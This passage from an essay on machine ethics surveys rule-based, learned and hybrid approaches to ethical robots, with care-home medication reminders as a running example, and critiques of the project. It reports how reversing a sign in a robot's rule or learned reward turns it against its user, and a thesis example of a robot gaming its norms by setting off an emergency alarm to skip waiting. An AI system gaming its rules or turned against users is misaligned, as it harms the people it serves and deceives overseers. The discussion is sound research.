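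Malle objected that human norms are too numerous to program. Defenders of writing rules in advance reply that a robot needs only the rules for its own job. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) think that although it may be hard to state what makes a good person, it should be easier to state what makes a good driver. The Andersons, in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, similarly expect most ethicists to agree about what is permissible in many of the situations a particular robot is likely to face. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide by itself.

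Even one job can need a lot of rules, though. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to one region would take nearly 200 rules, ranked in several ways, and a nationwide public consultation.

### A robot that simulates what happens next

Arkin's ethical governor, an early design for enforcing written rules, blocks any proposed action that violates a stored constraint. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) classify Arkin's work as simulation-based. Winfield's team wanted to test rules on real robots. Their rules concerned the results of actions, so the robot had to predict those results before applying the rules.

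Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called their solution a consequence engine. It runs beside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats these steps every half second:

1. A tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and of everyone nearby.
2. The engine lists the robot's possible next actions. In the experiments these were 30 points on a grid that the robot could move to.
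3. It simulates each action ten seconds ahead, using a copy of the robot's own controller and a simple model of how the others will move.
4. It scores each predicted outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for each person.
5. An ethical rule uses the scores to adjust the robot's choice of action.

The number of actions depends on the simulator's speed. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each.

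The paper illustrates the scoring with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground, and the robot can choose from only four actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
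| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead right, because a collision gives her a danger score of 4 and every other action gives her a 10. A robot forbidden ever to bump into people would have stood still and let her fall. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but they do not suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

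In the experiments, the hole was a marked-off area 60 centimetres square. Small wheeled robots, which could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, stood in for the people. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations. When the robot with the engine was alone, it avoided the hole every time. In every run where another robot headed for the hole, the robot with the engine left its own route and got in the way, making the other robot turn aside.

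The team then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, even though it had time to save at least one. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) explained that videos of the failures showed the robot setting off towards one of the others, detecting the second and changing direction. Because the engine reconsidered its choice every half second and had no reason to prefer either robot, it could keep switching between them until it was too late to save either. The team had chosen not to program a rule for such cases, partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide what the rule should be.

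This failure supports the case for written rules. The team could see what was missing, and they could probably stop the dithering by adding a rule that once the robot has set off towards somebody, it keeps going until she is safe. If a neural network had learned to rescue people and then dithered, nobody could have pointed to a missing rule. But the added rule is also a moral choice, because it favours whoever the robot notices first, which in a nursing home might be whoever is sitting nearest the door.

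Vanderelst and Winfield later applied the idea to Nao robots, programming Asimov's three laws into a separate "Ethical Layer" that could in principle supervise many kinds of robot. When nobody else was at risk, the robot turned away from a dangerous spot unless ordered to go there. When a second Nao, playing the human, headed for danger, the robot paused the order it was carrying out, stopped the other Nao, and then resumed the order.

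Unlike a pure filter, the layer can generate other options if no proposal is acceptable, such as warning someone before opening a door. The design also includes a part that would turn the scores into an explanation for the person concerned, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not build it for these experiments.

### Proving what a rule-following robot will do

Testing a robot in 33 runs shows only how it behaved in those runs. Engineers can learn more from model checking, in which a program goes through every sequence of events that a model of the system allows and tests whether a given statement holds in all of them.

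Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this to the consequence engine. The physical arena allows endless variations, so they rebuilt the problem on a grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two people who each had a 50% chance of stepping towards it at every turn. The model checker could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. It did prove two weaker statements:

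- If the robot registered that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to her, she never fell in.
- The engine chose an action that let a person fall only if every other action would have let someone fall too.

The first statement holds for both people, which is surprising because a robot that could reach either of two people in danger might have to abandon one. Dennis and colleagues explain that this situation never arose on their grid, because whenever both people moved towards the hole together, the robot happened to have no clear path to one of them. The proof might well fail with a different starting layout or a robot that chose its first move differently.

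A proof of this sort therefore covers the program and the model, but not the world. Engineers might prove that a care robot never brings a tablet back to a resident whom it has recorded as refusing, but the proof does not protect her if the microphone misses her refusal. The Ethan system has a similar restriction. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports a proof that Ethan picked a plan that broke an ethical principle only when all the other plans were worse. But Ethan was meant for exceptional circumstances, and its designers assumed that other tests had already covered the robot's ordinary behaviour.

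Researchers can now check much richer rules than these. The SLEEC framework (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements) helps people turn what they expect of a robot into precise rules that software can check. The computer scientist Radu Calinescu presented it at a tutorial on formal ethical agents in Manchester in November 2026, which Scallan (2026) describes in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*.

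*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) sets out the language for these rules. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped to design it and strongly preferred its wording to the alternatives. Each rule has a trigger and a response, and can also have a deadline and exceptions that begin with "unless". For example, a firefighting drone has to sound an alarm when its camera starts recording, unless somebody is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case there is probably a fire and it may just film.

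Software then looks for rules that conflict. A nursing home might write these two:

- When medicine is due, offer it within 10 minutes.
- When the resident refuses medicine, do not offer it again within 60 minutes.

Writing rules in advance allows conflicts between them to be found before the robot is used. Suppose a care robot must offer a resident her medicine within ten minutes of the time it is due, and must wait an hour after a refusal before offering it again. If the medicine is due at 8.00 but the robot arrives early and she refuses at 7.55, the robot must offer it again by 8.10 and must not offer it before 8.55. The people who wrote the rules can add an "unless" to one of them before the conflict affects a resident. Once the rules are consistent, a model checker compares them with the design of the robot's software. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro,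 Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) applies the whole process, from collecting the norms to verifying the design, to a robot that helps people dress.

None of this can establish that the rules are good. The rule "Force every refused tablet" is consistent, and a robot could comply with it perfectly. The people who write the rules have to settle among themselves whether the rules are good, and moral theory gives them no agreed procedure. At the Manchester tutorial, the economist Marcus Pivato went through several ways of choosing when moral theories disagree. One proposal, with which Pivato had little sympathy, was to treat the theories as voters and count their votes.

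European law also distinguishes between fixed controllers and ones that change. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. Makers of many other machines may do their own assessment. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space, keep records of its safety decisions and remain open to correction at all times. These requirements concern safety functions, such as stopping when somebody comes too close, and would not determine whether a robot should accept a refusal. But a company whose robot learns when to stop from nurses' corrections will have to prove considerably more than one whose robot follows a fixed stopping rule.

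### Turning a helpful robot against its user

The clarity of written rules is also a weakness, because anyone who can find a rule can change it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game in which the player guesses which of two buttons on the floor is correct, instead of which cup hides a ball. One Nao played the human, who did not know the answer, and the other played an assistant that did. About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the human was heading for and considered five actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.

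The assistant scored each predicted outcome for the human with

q_h = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

where *d* is her final distance in metres from the wrong button. If she ends up on the wrong button, the score is about 0.08, and if she ends up a metre or more away, it is almost 1. A matching score, q_e, depends on where the assistant itself ends up. The 2016 preprint of the paper shows that one line determines which score the assistant tries to maximise.

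| Version | Score it maximises | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Pointed out the right button when she headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q_e | Went to the right button itself, whatever she chose |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button when she headed for the right one |

Adding a minus sign is enough to produce the aggressive version. This works because the robot can predict what the person will do and tell what she wants, and it needs both abilities to help her. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is hardly surprising. They worry more about misuse by a manufacturer who wants an advantage over naive customers, a user or engineer who picks the wrong settings, or a hacker who gets into a whole fleet of cars. They suggest encrypting the rules, or having each robot check its rules against a secure server and operate without explicit ethics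 if the check fails. They don't expect either measure to stop a determined attacker, and they conclude that the danger casts serious doubt on putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

They also argue that explicit rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable", because its behaviour depends on a few lines of code that an attacker can target. They accept that hackers can also attack robots without such rules, but say those robots are much harder to turn into weapons.

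Learning seems to make a robot harder to corrupt if the robot simply copies demonstrations, because it has no score to reverse. An attacker would have to retrain it or corrupt its examples. But if a robot has learned a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, an attacker can reverse its behavior by multiplying the learned weights by −1. A robot that carried coffee around laptops will then steer toward them. Learning may not protect a robot run by a language model either. When Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini to treat good as bad, its agreement with people fell sharply, but a long written constitution restored most of it. The explicit rules provided the protection in that test, although an attacker who could also edit the constitution would get around it.

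Written rules are also easier to inspect after an attack. Software can detect that somebody has altered a file, whether it contains rules or the millions of numbers in a network. An inspector can then read altered rules to see what the change does, but if a network was altered, the inspector would have to test the robot's behaviour again and might miss a change that affects only one resident.

### Why learned rewards may need rules beside them

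Many researchers would rather combine rules with learning than choose between them. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz argued that inverse reinforcement learning cannot give a robot ethics by itself, because moral appraisal involves more than a model of how people behave. Many norms extend over time. If a robot promises at four o'clock to come back at six, nobody could detect that obligation by looking at the room at five. Moral appraisal also involves counterfactuals, or what someone should have done or would have done if things had been different. They therefore favoured a hybrid system that learns but also holds explicit norms.

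A designer could include the promise in the state, like the number of earlier refusals, but would have to know in advance that promises matter, which is close to writing a norm. A robot with only a reward function could calculate what it would have done if the missed medicine had been insulin, but it could not name the norm that made the difference. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds that rewards settle moral conflicts without anyone having openly decided them. For example, whether a robot would push one person into a river to save several others depends on how the penalties and bonuses add up.

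The hybrids that follow divide the work between rules and learning in quite different ways.

### A principle learned from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons use learning to find a rule and then stop learning. They start from the philosopher David Ross's 1930 theory that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, any of which can give way to another. Susan Anderson, quoted in *The ethical robot* (Buckley and Eckhardt, 2010), says few people adopted the theory because Ross gave no principle for deciding between the duties when they conflict. The Andersons had a program find such a principle from cases on which ethicists agreed, as they had in their earlier work on refused treatment.

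The Nao robot that reminds patients to take their medicine has three duties: preventing harm, promoting the patient's welfare and respecting her autonomy. The principle the program found requires the robot to challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

In an example with invented values, each duty is scored from −2 (severely violated) to +2 (fully satisfied), and a resident refuses either a painkiller or a blood-pressure tablet.

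| Medicine | Robot's action | Prevent harm | Promote welfare | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Accept the refusal | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Painkiller | Remind her again | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Blood-pressure tablet | Accept the refusal | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Blood-pressure tablet | Remind her again | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A robot that added up the values would accept both refusals, because the sums are identical. Under the Andersons' principle, the robot accepts her refusal of the painkiller, because doing so causes no harm and the loss of welfare is not severe. It reminds her again about the blood-pressure tablet, because accepting that refusal would fail to prevent harm.

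On the real robot, the values change over time. The overseer, typically a doctor, enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest good it could do, and how long the harm would take to be felt and the good to be lost. If the harm from a missed blood-pressure tablet would grow steadily to 2 over twelve hours, it would reach the level shown as −1 in the table after six. The robot has no option to use force. It reminds the patient when the principle starts to favour reminding, and emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

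This combination keeps most of the advantages of a written rule. The learning happens while engineers design the software, so the principle can't drift once the robot is at work. The principle fits in a sentence that anyone can read, and the robot can cite it as a reason. The Andersons proposed testing such a system with an ethical Turing test. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) explains that the machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's.

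But many of the ethical decisions lie outside the principle. The doctor decides how much harm a missed dose does. Someone has already decided that three duties are enough, and this version of the robot assumes that the patient is a competent adult. Because the program learns only from cases on which ethicists agree, it has no examples of the disputed cases where staff most want help.

### Learning reasons from a moral judge

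Dargasz's robot can keep learning rules from feedback, so it comes closer to being taught. In a simulated world, it has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and the robot could knock them into the river. People also sometimes fall in, and they drown unless the robot rescues them.

The robot represents what it has learned as default rules, which hold unless something more important overrides them:

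- If somebody is in the water, rescue her.
- If somebody is on the bridge, do not push her off.

The robot starts without ethical rules, so it delivers its package while a person drowns. A "moral judge", which Dargasz imagines as a group of people with a stake in the robot's behaviour, then tells it that somebody being in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot stores this as a new default rule. If it later faces both a drowning person and someone blocking the bridge, and makes the wrong choice, the judge tells it which reason takes priority, and it ranks the rules accordingly.

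Separate parts of the software then turn the obligations into behaviour. A "shield" enforces prohibitions, such as not pushing anyone, by removing the forbidden actions before the robot can choose them. A neural network learns by trial and error how to carry out tasks, such as a rescue.

A nurse robot could learn the same way. One correction might teach it that a refusal is a reason to put the tablet away, and another that a dangerous missed dose is a reason to call a nurse. Because the rules are ranked rather than weighted, they avoid a problem with Malle's planner, in which enough minor norms could outweigh the prohibition on force.

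The design guarantees that the robot acts on the obligations it derives from its reasons, and that it derives the same obligations whenever it recognises the same morally relevant facts. Repainting the bridge should therefore not change whom the robot rescues. Training a robot only on rewards does not guarantee either property.

Dargasz says that this makes the robot's actions justifiable only if its reasons are sound. If a judge teaches it that a late delivery is a reason to push people aside, it will push them aside every time. The guarantee also depends on the robot noticing that somebody is in the water. The ranking is the same in every context, although Dargasz accepts that people's intuitions about the blocked bridge depend on how likely the robot is to knock somebody in and how likely it is to still reach the drowning person. A robot that puts rescue first would risk one life even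 for a tiny chance of saving another.

The experiments replaced the judge with a program that applied fixed rules and always identified which reason the robot had missed. Nurses' corrections are less precise. When a nurse calls out "Not now!", the robot has to work out whether the reason was the resident, the hour or the noise.

### A robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur keep a short list of written rules but let the robot make exceptions to them. Their simulated care robot reminds a resident to take her medicine. She repeatedly postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it but still doesn't take the medicine. One rule forbids the robot from disobeying her instructions. Another requires it to report her to a care worker if she acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. The robot could instead remind her again, or just record the missed dose, which breaks the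 reporting rule but respects her choice.

The robot may break a rule only if two conditions hold. For the first, it looks up the three most similar cases in a database of opinions from a practitioner with more than ten years of experience in elder care, and these must favour breaking the rule. The second depends on the robot's "character", which consists of settings for autonomy, well-being and willingness to take risks.

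The autonomy setting works like this. Obeying the resident scores 1 for autonomy, only recording the missed dose scores 0.5, reporting her scores −0.7 and physically restraining her scores −1. To break a rule for the sake of autonomy, an action has to score at least

(10 − C) / 10

where C is the setting. If a home sets C to 8, the threshold is 0.2 and recording passes. If it sets C to 3, the threshold is 0.7 and recording fails, so the robot won't break the reporting rule. Recording also has to satisfy limits on risk and on loss of well-being.

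Ramanayake and Nallur compared four robot characters in six cases. The characters behaved differently mainly when the medicine was minor. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, a robot that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk eventually just recorded the missed dose. One that favoured autonomy but avoided risk kept giving reminders, and one that favoured well-being alerted the care worker. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four raised the alarm, because the practitioner's opinions did not support breaking the rule.

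Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. The exception was a 2 for a robot that kept on reminding the resident. These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the ethicists had to take the robot's character into account. In a more serious case, one ethicist gave two robots lower ratings because robots that favoured autonomy so strongly should have overridden the practitioner's advice. Those ratings reflect whether the robots acted in character, but a resident's family might care more about whether somebody had called for help.

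The settings make it easy to adapt one robot to many homes, and the robot can list the rules and past cases behind each decision. But Vanderelst and Winfield worry about user-adjustable ethics settings and would not give robots any. A manager tired of being called out at night could turn down the setting for well-being. The robot would then leave more missed doses unreported, even though it would still explain its decisions accurately.

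### Pinocchio and his advisers

The Andersons rely on ethicists who agree, and Ramanayake and Nallur rely on one practitioner. Alcaraz expects people to disagree, so the π-NoCCHIO system gives a reward-seeking agent a panel of advisers. Each adviser is an "avatar", a stored model of how one interested party argues about norms.

In Alcaraz's example, a robot taxi is subject to a norm against stopping on the road. The avatars of the taxi company and the police contribute these arguments:

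- Taxis may stop, to let passengers in and out (taxi company).
- That exception does not apply to a taxi that is off duty (taxi company).
- Nor does it apply if there is a parking space nearby (police).
- Nor does it apply on a high-speed road (police).

When the taxi stops, software works out which arguments survive attacks from the others. If the taxi is on duty in an ordinary street with no parking space nearby, its exception holds and the norm does not apply. If there was a space nearby, the police argument defeats the exception, so the norm applies and the system records a violation. If two arguments attack each other, a fixed ranking of the parties decides between them.

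The taxi learns from these verdicts by reinforcement learning. It separately estimates the reward and the number of violations each action will lead to, and prioritizes avoiding violations. Extra fares therefore can't make up for a violation, as they could if both were combined into one score. On a ward, the avatars might represent residents, relatives, nurses and the manager, and anyone could look up whose argument had excused the robot.

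Collecting the arguments takes a lot of expert work, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. The advisers judge what has happened only after the robot has acted, so the robot has to break norms to learn them, which is tolerable only in simulation. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

While developing the system, Alcaraz noticed that a robot can also game its norms, a problem the thesis calls norm avoidance. If a norm has an exception, a robot rewarded for finishing its task may learn to bring that exception about. Suppose a care robot has to wait for an answer before it enters a bedroom, except in an emergency, and waiting slows down its round. It could learn to set off the emergency alarm and walk straight in without breaking any written norm. Alcaraz proposes training methods to prevent this, but a nurse who saw it happen once would immediately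 know that something was wrong and could say so.

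## The case against giving robots moral decisions

All the approaches described so far try to improve robots' moral decisions. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey would rather keep robots out of situations that call for them, and several philosophers agree. Critics argue that robots cannot be moral agents, that calling a robot "ethical" misleads people and lets its makers and owners avoid responsibility, and that a morally competent robot would be unwelcome even if someone could build one. These three arguments need to be tested separately, because a robot that behaved as well as people would weaken some of them and strengthen others.

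### Morality and living bodies

Sharkey takes the biological argument from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who starts with self-preservation. An animal that feels pain avoids injury. In mammals, the chemistry of attachment extends this concern to offspring and other kin, so a mother suffers when her young are in danger and feels pleasure when they are safe. More complex social life builds on these feelings. People enjoy approval and are hurt by being shunned, so they absorb the standards of their group. Churchland also thinks morality depends on recognising what others think and feel, solving problems in a social setting and learning social practices.

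A robot has no living body and feels no pain, so Sharkey infers that it can't care about itself, let alone extend that care to anyone else. Sharkey also asks how a robot without guilt or regret could reflect on the effects of its actions and change its behaviour. A nurse who has forced a tablet on a resident may regret it and never do it again, while a robot would continue its round without regret.

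This argument makes one claim about what robots are and another about what they can learn. The first is plausible but unproven. Churchland explains how mammals came to be moral, but that doesn't rule out something else becoming moral by another route. Sharkey accepts that nobody can prove robots won't become conscious, and thinks the dispute is a matter of belief. Still, nobody has produced good evidence that any robot feels anything, so there is little reason at present to call one a moral agent.

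The claim about learning is weaker. According to Sharkey, Malle thinks a robot without emotions could recognise that somebody has broken a norm. People need empathy to balance their own goals against what they owe to others, but a robot would have no selfish tendencies to restrain. It would need to be able to receive blame and take it into account next time. The robot in the Norm Learning Game does something like this without feeling regret. When a nurse tells it that announcing itself is more important, it raises a number and knocks.

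Formosa and Ryan similarly think, in *Making Moral Machines*, that programmers can reproduce the function of guilt without the feeling. One of Arkin's military designs includes an "ethical adaptor" that tightens the robot's constraints according to the results of its actions. A care robot with such a module might grip everyone more lightly after one resident cries out when it takes her arm.

But people can also feel guilty when nobody has complained. A nurse may realise on the bus home that she was sharp with a resident who said nothing about it. A robot that changes only when somebody objects would learn nothing from such an incident. Its designers could make it check its conduct against its norms each day, but it would find only the wrongs those norms already cover.

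The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that empathy is essential to morality. As Sharkey reports, Prinz argues that empathy is a weak motive and prone to bias, and that anger and disapproval are more likely foundations for moral judgement. People sometimes cite psychopaths, who lack empathy and reason poorly about morality, as evidence that empathy is essential. Prinz replies that psychopaths also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment, so their case doesn't show this.

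Prinz thinks that moral judgement, development and motivation all require emotions. If he is right, a robot without emotions would lack both human-level moral judgement and moral agency. Malle thinks such a robot could make human-level moral judgements. An experiment could test whether it reaches sound verdicts in new cases, but Prinz could still deny that those verdicts were moral judgements.

Another reply is to accept that bodies and feelings matter and try to give robots a version of them. The roboticist Minoru Asada has proposed giving robots an artificial sense of pain, from which empathy might develop in stages. A robot would first register damage to itself and later share in the pain of others. Asada's proposal follows Churchland's order of development fairly closely, as do the simulated hormones that Balkenius and colleagues propose. If it worked, it would answer the claim about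 learning, but Sharkey could still object that having a pain signal is not the same as feeling pain.

Keith Miller and colleagues set a standard for ethical decision-making that doesn't mention feelings. As Sharkey describes it, a machine must be able to sense some of the world, measure how acceptable the current situation is, and reprogram itself to do better in future. Winfield's hole-avoiding robot fails this standard because it keeps no record of its past decisions and their outcomes. A robot that people teach by correction comes much closer to meeting it. So by this standard, which comes from critics of calling machines "ethical", a taught robot has a better claim to the word than one with fixed rules.

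If a robot behaved as well as people do, the biological argument would still be a reason to doubt that it is a moral agent, but no longer much of a reason to keep it off a hospital ward. Life-and-death decisions may be an exception. Bonnie Docherty, an opponent of autonomous weapons, argues that robots should not decide to kill because they "could not truly understand the value of any human life". Her objection doesn't depend on how often the robot chooses the wrong target. A family might object for the same reason to a machine deciding to stop a relative's treatment, even if doctors would have made the same decision.

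### Who is responsible for an "ethical" robot?

Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller think that the question of whether computers can be moral agents has no right answer to discover. According to Sharkey, they fear that calling computers moral agents would distance developers, owners and users from their responsibility for the machines.

Johnson gives the example of a landmine. The people who designed, built and laid it are far away by the time somebody steps on it, but they are still responsible. They would remain responsible for a more advanced mine that assessed its surroundings before deciding whether to explode, because people would have developed the rules for that decision. In Johnson's view, the device, its designer and its user together form a moral entity that others can judge, but the device alone is not a moral agent.

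Some philosophers of technology think this leaves out how much devices shape what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes Peter-Paul Verbeek, who calls technological artefacts "active mediators" of human action. For example, a robot that repeats its reminder every ten minutes may wear a resident down until she takes the tablet, although no one on the staff decided to pressure her. This makes it harder to work out whom to blame, though it gives no reason to blame the robot.

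The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls terms such as "ethical" and "humane" linguistic Trojan horses because they imply human qualities that the machine doesn't have. When Arkin writes that robots could be more humane than soldiers, readers may imagine that the robots feel mercy and compassion. Amanda Sharkey suggests plainer descriptions. She would call Arkin's governor a "military situation advisor" and describe Winfield's robots in terms of safety and the Andersons' work in terms of patient reminders.

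The philosophers van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, extend this into a case against the whole project. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions, beyond safety and security, without a person's input at the time. They argue that calling a robot moral invites users to believe that it cares about them, which may help to sell it. When other machines are dangerous, engineers add safety features, such as a guard over a lawn mower's blades, or limit where people may use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently, and would call a robot with such safeguards a safe robot rather than a moral one.

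They also distinguish being in a moral situation from having a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but the human operator makes the decisions. Similarly, a therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster doesn't need morals, but call the choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. They describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough:

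- The robot could prevent harm that it didn't cause, for instance by rescuing someone from a river.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a triage nurse does.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse her medicine.

A robot that considered only safety might try to ensure that a resident always took her tablets. Formosa and Ryan are right that this would be a moral failure and that a better sensor wouldn't fix it. But the example doesn't show that the robot must make the decision itself. It could report the refusal and leave the decision to a nurse, as Corti leaves decisions to the operator. Formosa and Ryan allow for this, since they would let a robot decide only when passing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. "Too inefficient" is a broad condition, because a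 short-staffed care home could invoke it every night.

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Poulsen argues that a therapy dog would be better for its patients if it could understand their values, however outlandish that sounds, and that the same is true of a care robot. For example, a robot that can't tell that a resident needs company may do everything safely and still leave her lonely.

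The two sides disagree less about responsibility than they appear to. In the same paper, the Andersons say they are glad that their machines are not full ethical agents, because they want the blame for bad behaviour to fall on the designers and builders. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as responsible even when they clearly aren't, so misplaced blame is a real danger. They propose to deal with it through regulation, which could make manufacturers or owners liable, or require users to buy insurance against the risks they impose on others. They also compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

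Insurance would compensate a victim, but Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that some people would still want somebody punished. Insurance also wouldn't settle who should have prevented the harm, which is especially hard to decide when the robot was taught. Suppose a robot learns from the night staff to ignore one resident's call bell. The manufacturer wrote the learning software, the staff set the bad example, and the manager chose them as teachers. Each could reasonably blame the others. A home that trains its own robot should therefore record who taught it what and name somebody to check the lessons.

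This second argument would still apply if a robot behaved as well as people do, and it might even be stronger. The more considerate a robot seems, the more readily people will assume that it has moral agency and can take the blame. But the argument is mainly about labels and liability, so it is not a reason to stop teaching robots considerate behavior such as knocking.

In the abstract of the talk "Against Ethical Robots" (Stanford HAI, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley*, 2020), the philosopher Ron Chrisley argues that a robot should not reason about its own obligations or about what it is morally permitted to do, because for the foreseeable future it will not be the kind of thing that can have obligations or permissions. Chrisley also argues that a system that merely turns inputs into outputs is too simple. Ethics requires sensitivity to what would happen in other circumstances, so at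 least part of the process has to involve deliberation. A related chapter, *A human-centered approach to AI ethics* (Chrisley, 2020), encourages people to stop designing robots as if they were human ethical deliberators.

On this view, a care robot could compare the results of putting the tablet away with those of calling a nurse, without reasoning about its own duty. Good behaviour wouldn't refute Chrisley, because a robot could behave well without having any obligations. But the practical difference may be small. A robot can plan with Malle's deontic force, for example, without assuming that it has a duty of its own.

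### Would a morally competent robot be welcome?

In *Ethical Machines?*, the philosopher Tubert presents a dilemma for anyone who wants a robot that is both ethical and adaptable. One option is to write ethics down as rules, which philosophers have tried to do for centuries without coming close to succeeding. The other is to let robots learn as children do. Parents teach a child not to lie, and she later learns that a lie can sometimes save a life. Tubert doubts that children could develop an adult conscience if nobody ever let them make mistakes, so a robot that learned this way would presumably have to make mistakes too.

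People tolerate one another's moral mistakes partly because they value freedom of choice. Most would object to conditioning criminals until they couldn't do wrong, as in the film *A Clockwork Orange*, even if it prevented crimes. Nobody values a robot's freedom in this way. Tubert notes that Microsoft took down its racist chatbot, while people who post racist comments stay on social media. Parents also eventually stop being responsible for their children, but it isn't clear when, if ever, a manufacturer would stop being responsible for its robot. Tubert tentatively suggests that codifying ethics may be the best way forward, but repeats that nobody is close to doing so.

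The dilemma is less severe if robots can make their mistakes where nobody gets hurt, as in the Norm Learning Game. Designers can also combine Tubert's two options by writing rules against the most serious wrongs and letting robots learn the rest. People will probably forgive a robot that forgets to knock, as long as it can't force anyone to take a tablet. But a game can't cover every situation, and some mistakes will affect real residents.

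Tubert's point about tolerance also suggests that matching human conduct may not be enough. Suppose nurses commit one serious lapse in every 10,000 visits, and a manufacturer has 5,000 robots that match them, each making 100 visits a day. The robots will commit about 50 serious lapses every day. Nurses making the same number of visits would do just as much harm, but their lapses would be spread among many employers, and each nurse would answer for her own. The robots' lapses would all be traced to one company, which might have to withdraw every robot after the first bad week.

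A different worry is that a robot able to revise its ethics might revise them badly. *Existentialist Risk*, which Tubert went on to write with the philosopher Justin Tiehen, comes close to this argument, though her 2018 article doesn't make it. According to Blackman's summary, they argue that an artificial general intelligence would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values people had given it, and conclude that aligning its values with human ones is impossible. That seems too strong, because a machine free to reject a value might still keep it, as most people who could give up their parents' belief in honesty do. The argument also gives no reason to prefer written rules to teaching, because a machine this capable could question either. It applies to robots with human-level judgement, and a robot that merely followed its ward's customs would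 not be free in this sense.

Winfield's doubts also apply to less advanced machines. Winfield thought ethical robots were impossible until 2014, then built one, and in 2015 wrote that explicit ethical agents have "huge potential for good" (Winfield, *How ethical is your ethical robot?*). The experiment in which a minus sign made a helpful robot act against its user changed Winfield's mind again. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield doubts the apparent moral duty to build ethical machines if people can, because somebody might corrupt the robot's ethics. No technical measure can stop an unscrupulous manufacturer, although damage to its reputation or compliance with published ethical standards might deter it. Winfield concludes that security needs laws as well as engineering, and that people must remain responsible for how robots behave.

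This objection would apply even if the robot behaved excellently, because it concerns what somebody could turn the robot into. The risk also depends on the robot. A hacked reminder robot can do less damage than a hacked fleet of cars, and a home could reduce the risk by choosing a robot too weak to hurt anyone. Winfield, in the paper with Poulsen and colleagues, still defends research on ethical robots as a way to find out what moral behaviour requires. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a reply to Sharkey, similarly supports continuing the research for what it teaches, without letting robots make the decisions.

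Robots that make moral decisions well could also harm the people around them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn of moral deskilling, in which people who hand their moral reasoning to machines get worse at it. They add that, for Aristotle and many later philosophers, practising moral judgement is part of living well. Formosa and Ryan reply that it would be perverse to reject better decisions merely so that people could keep making worse ones. People could still exercise their judgement in their own relationships and in novels and games.

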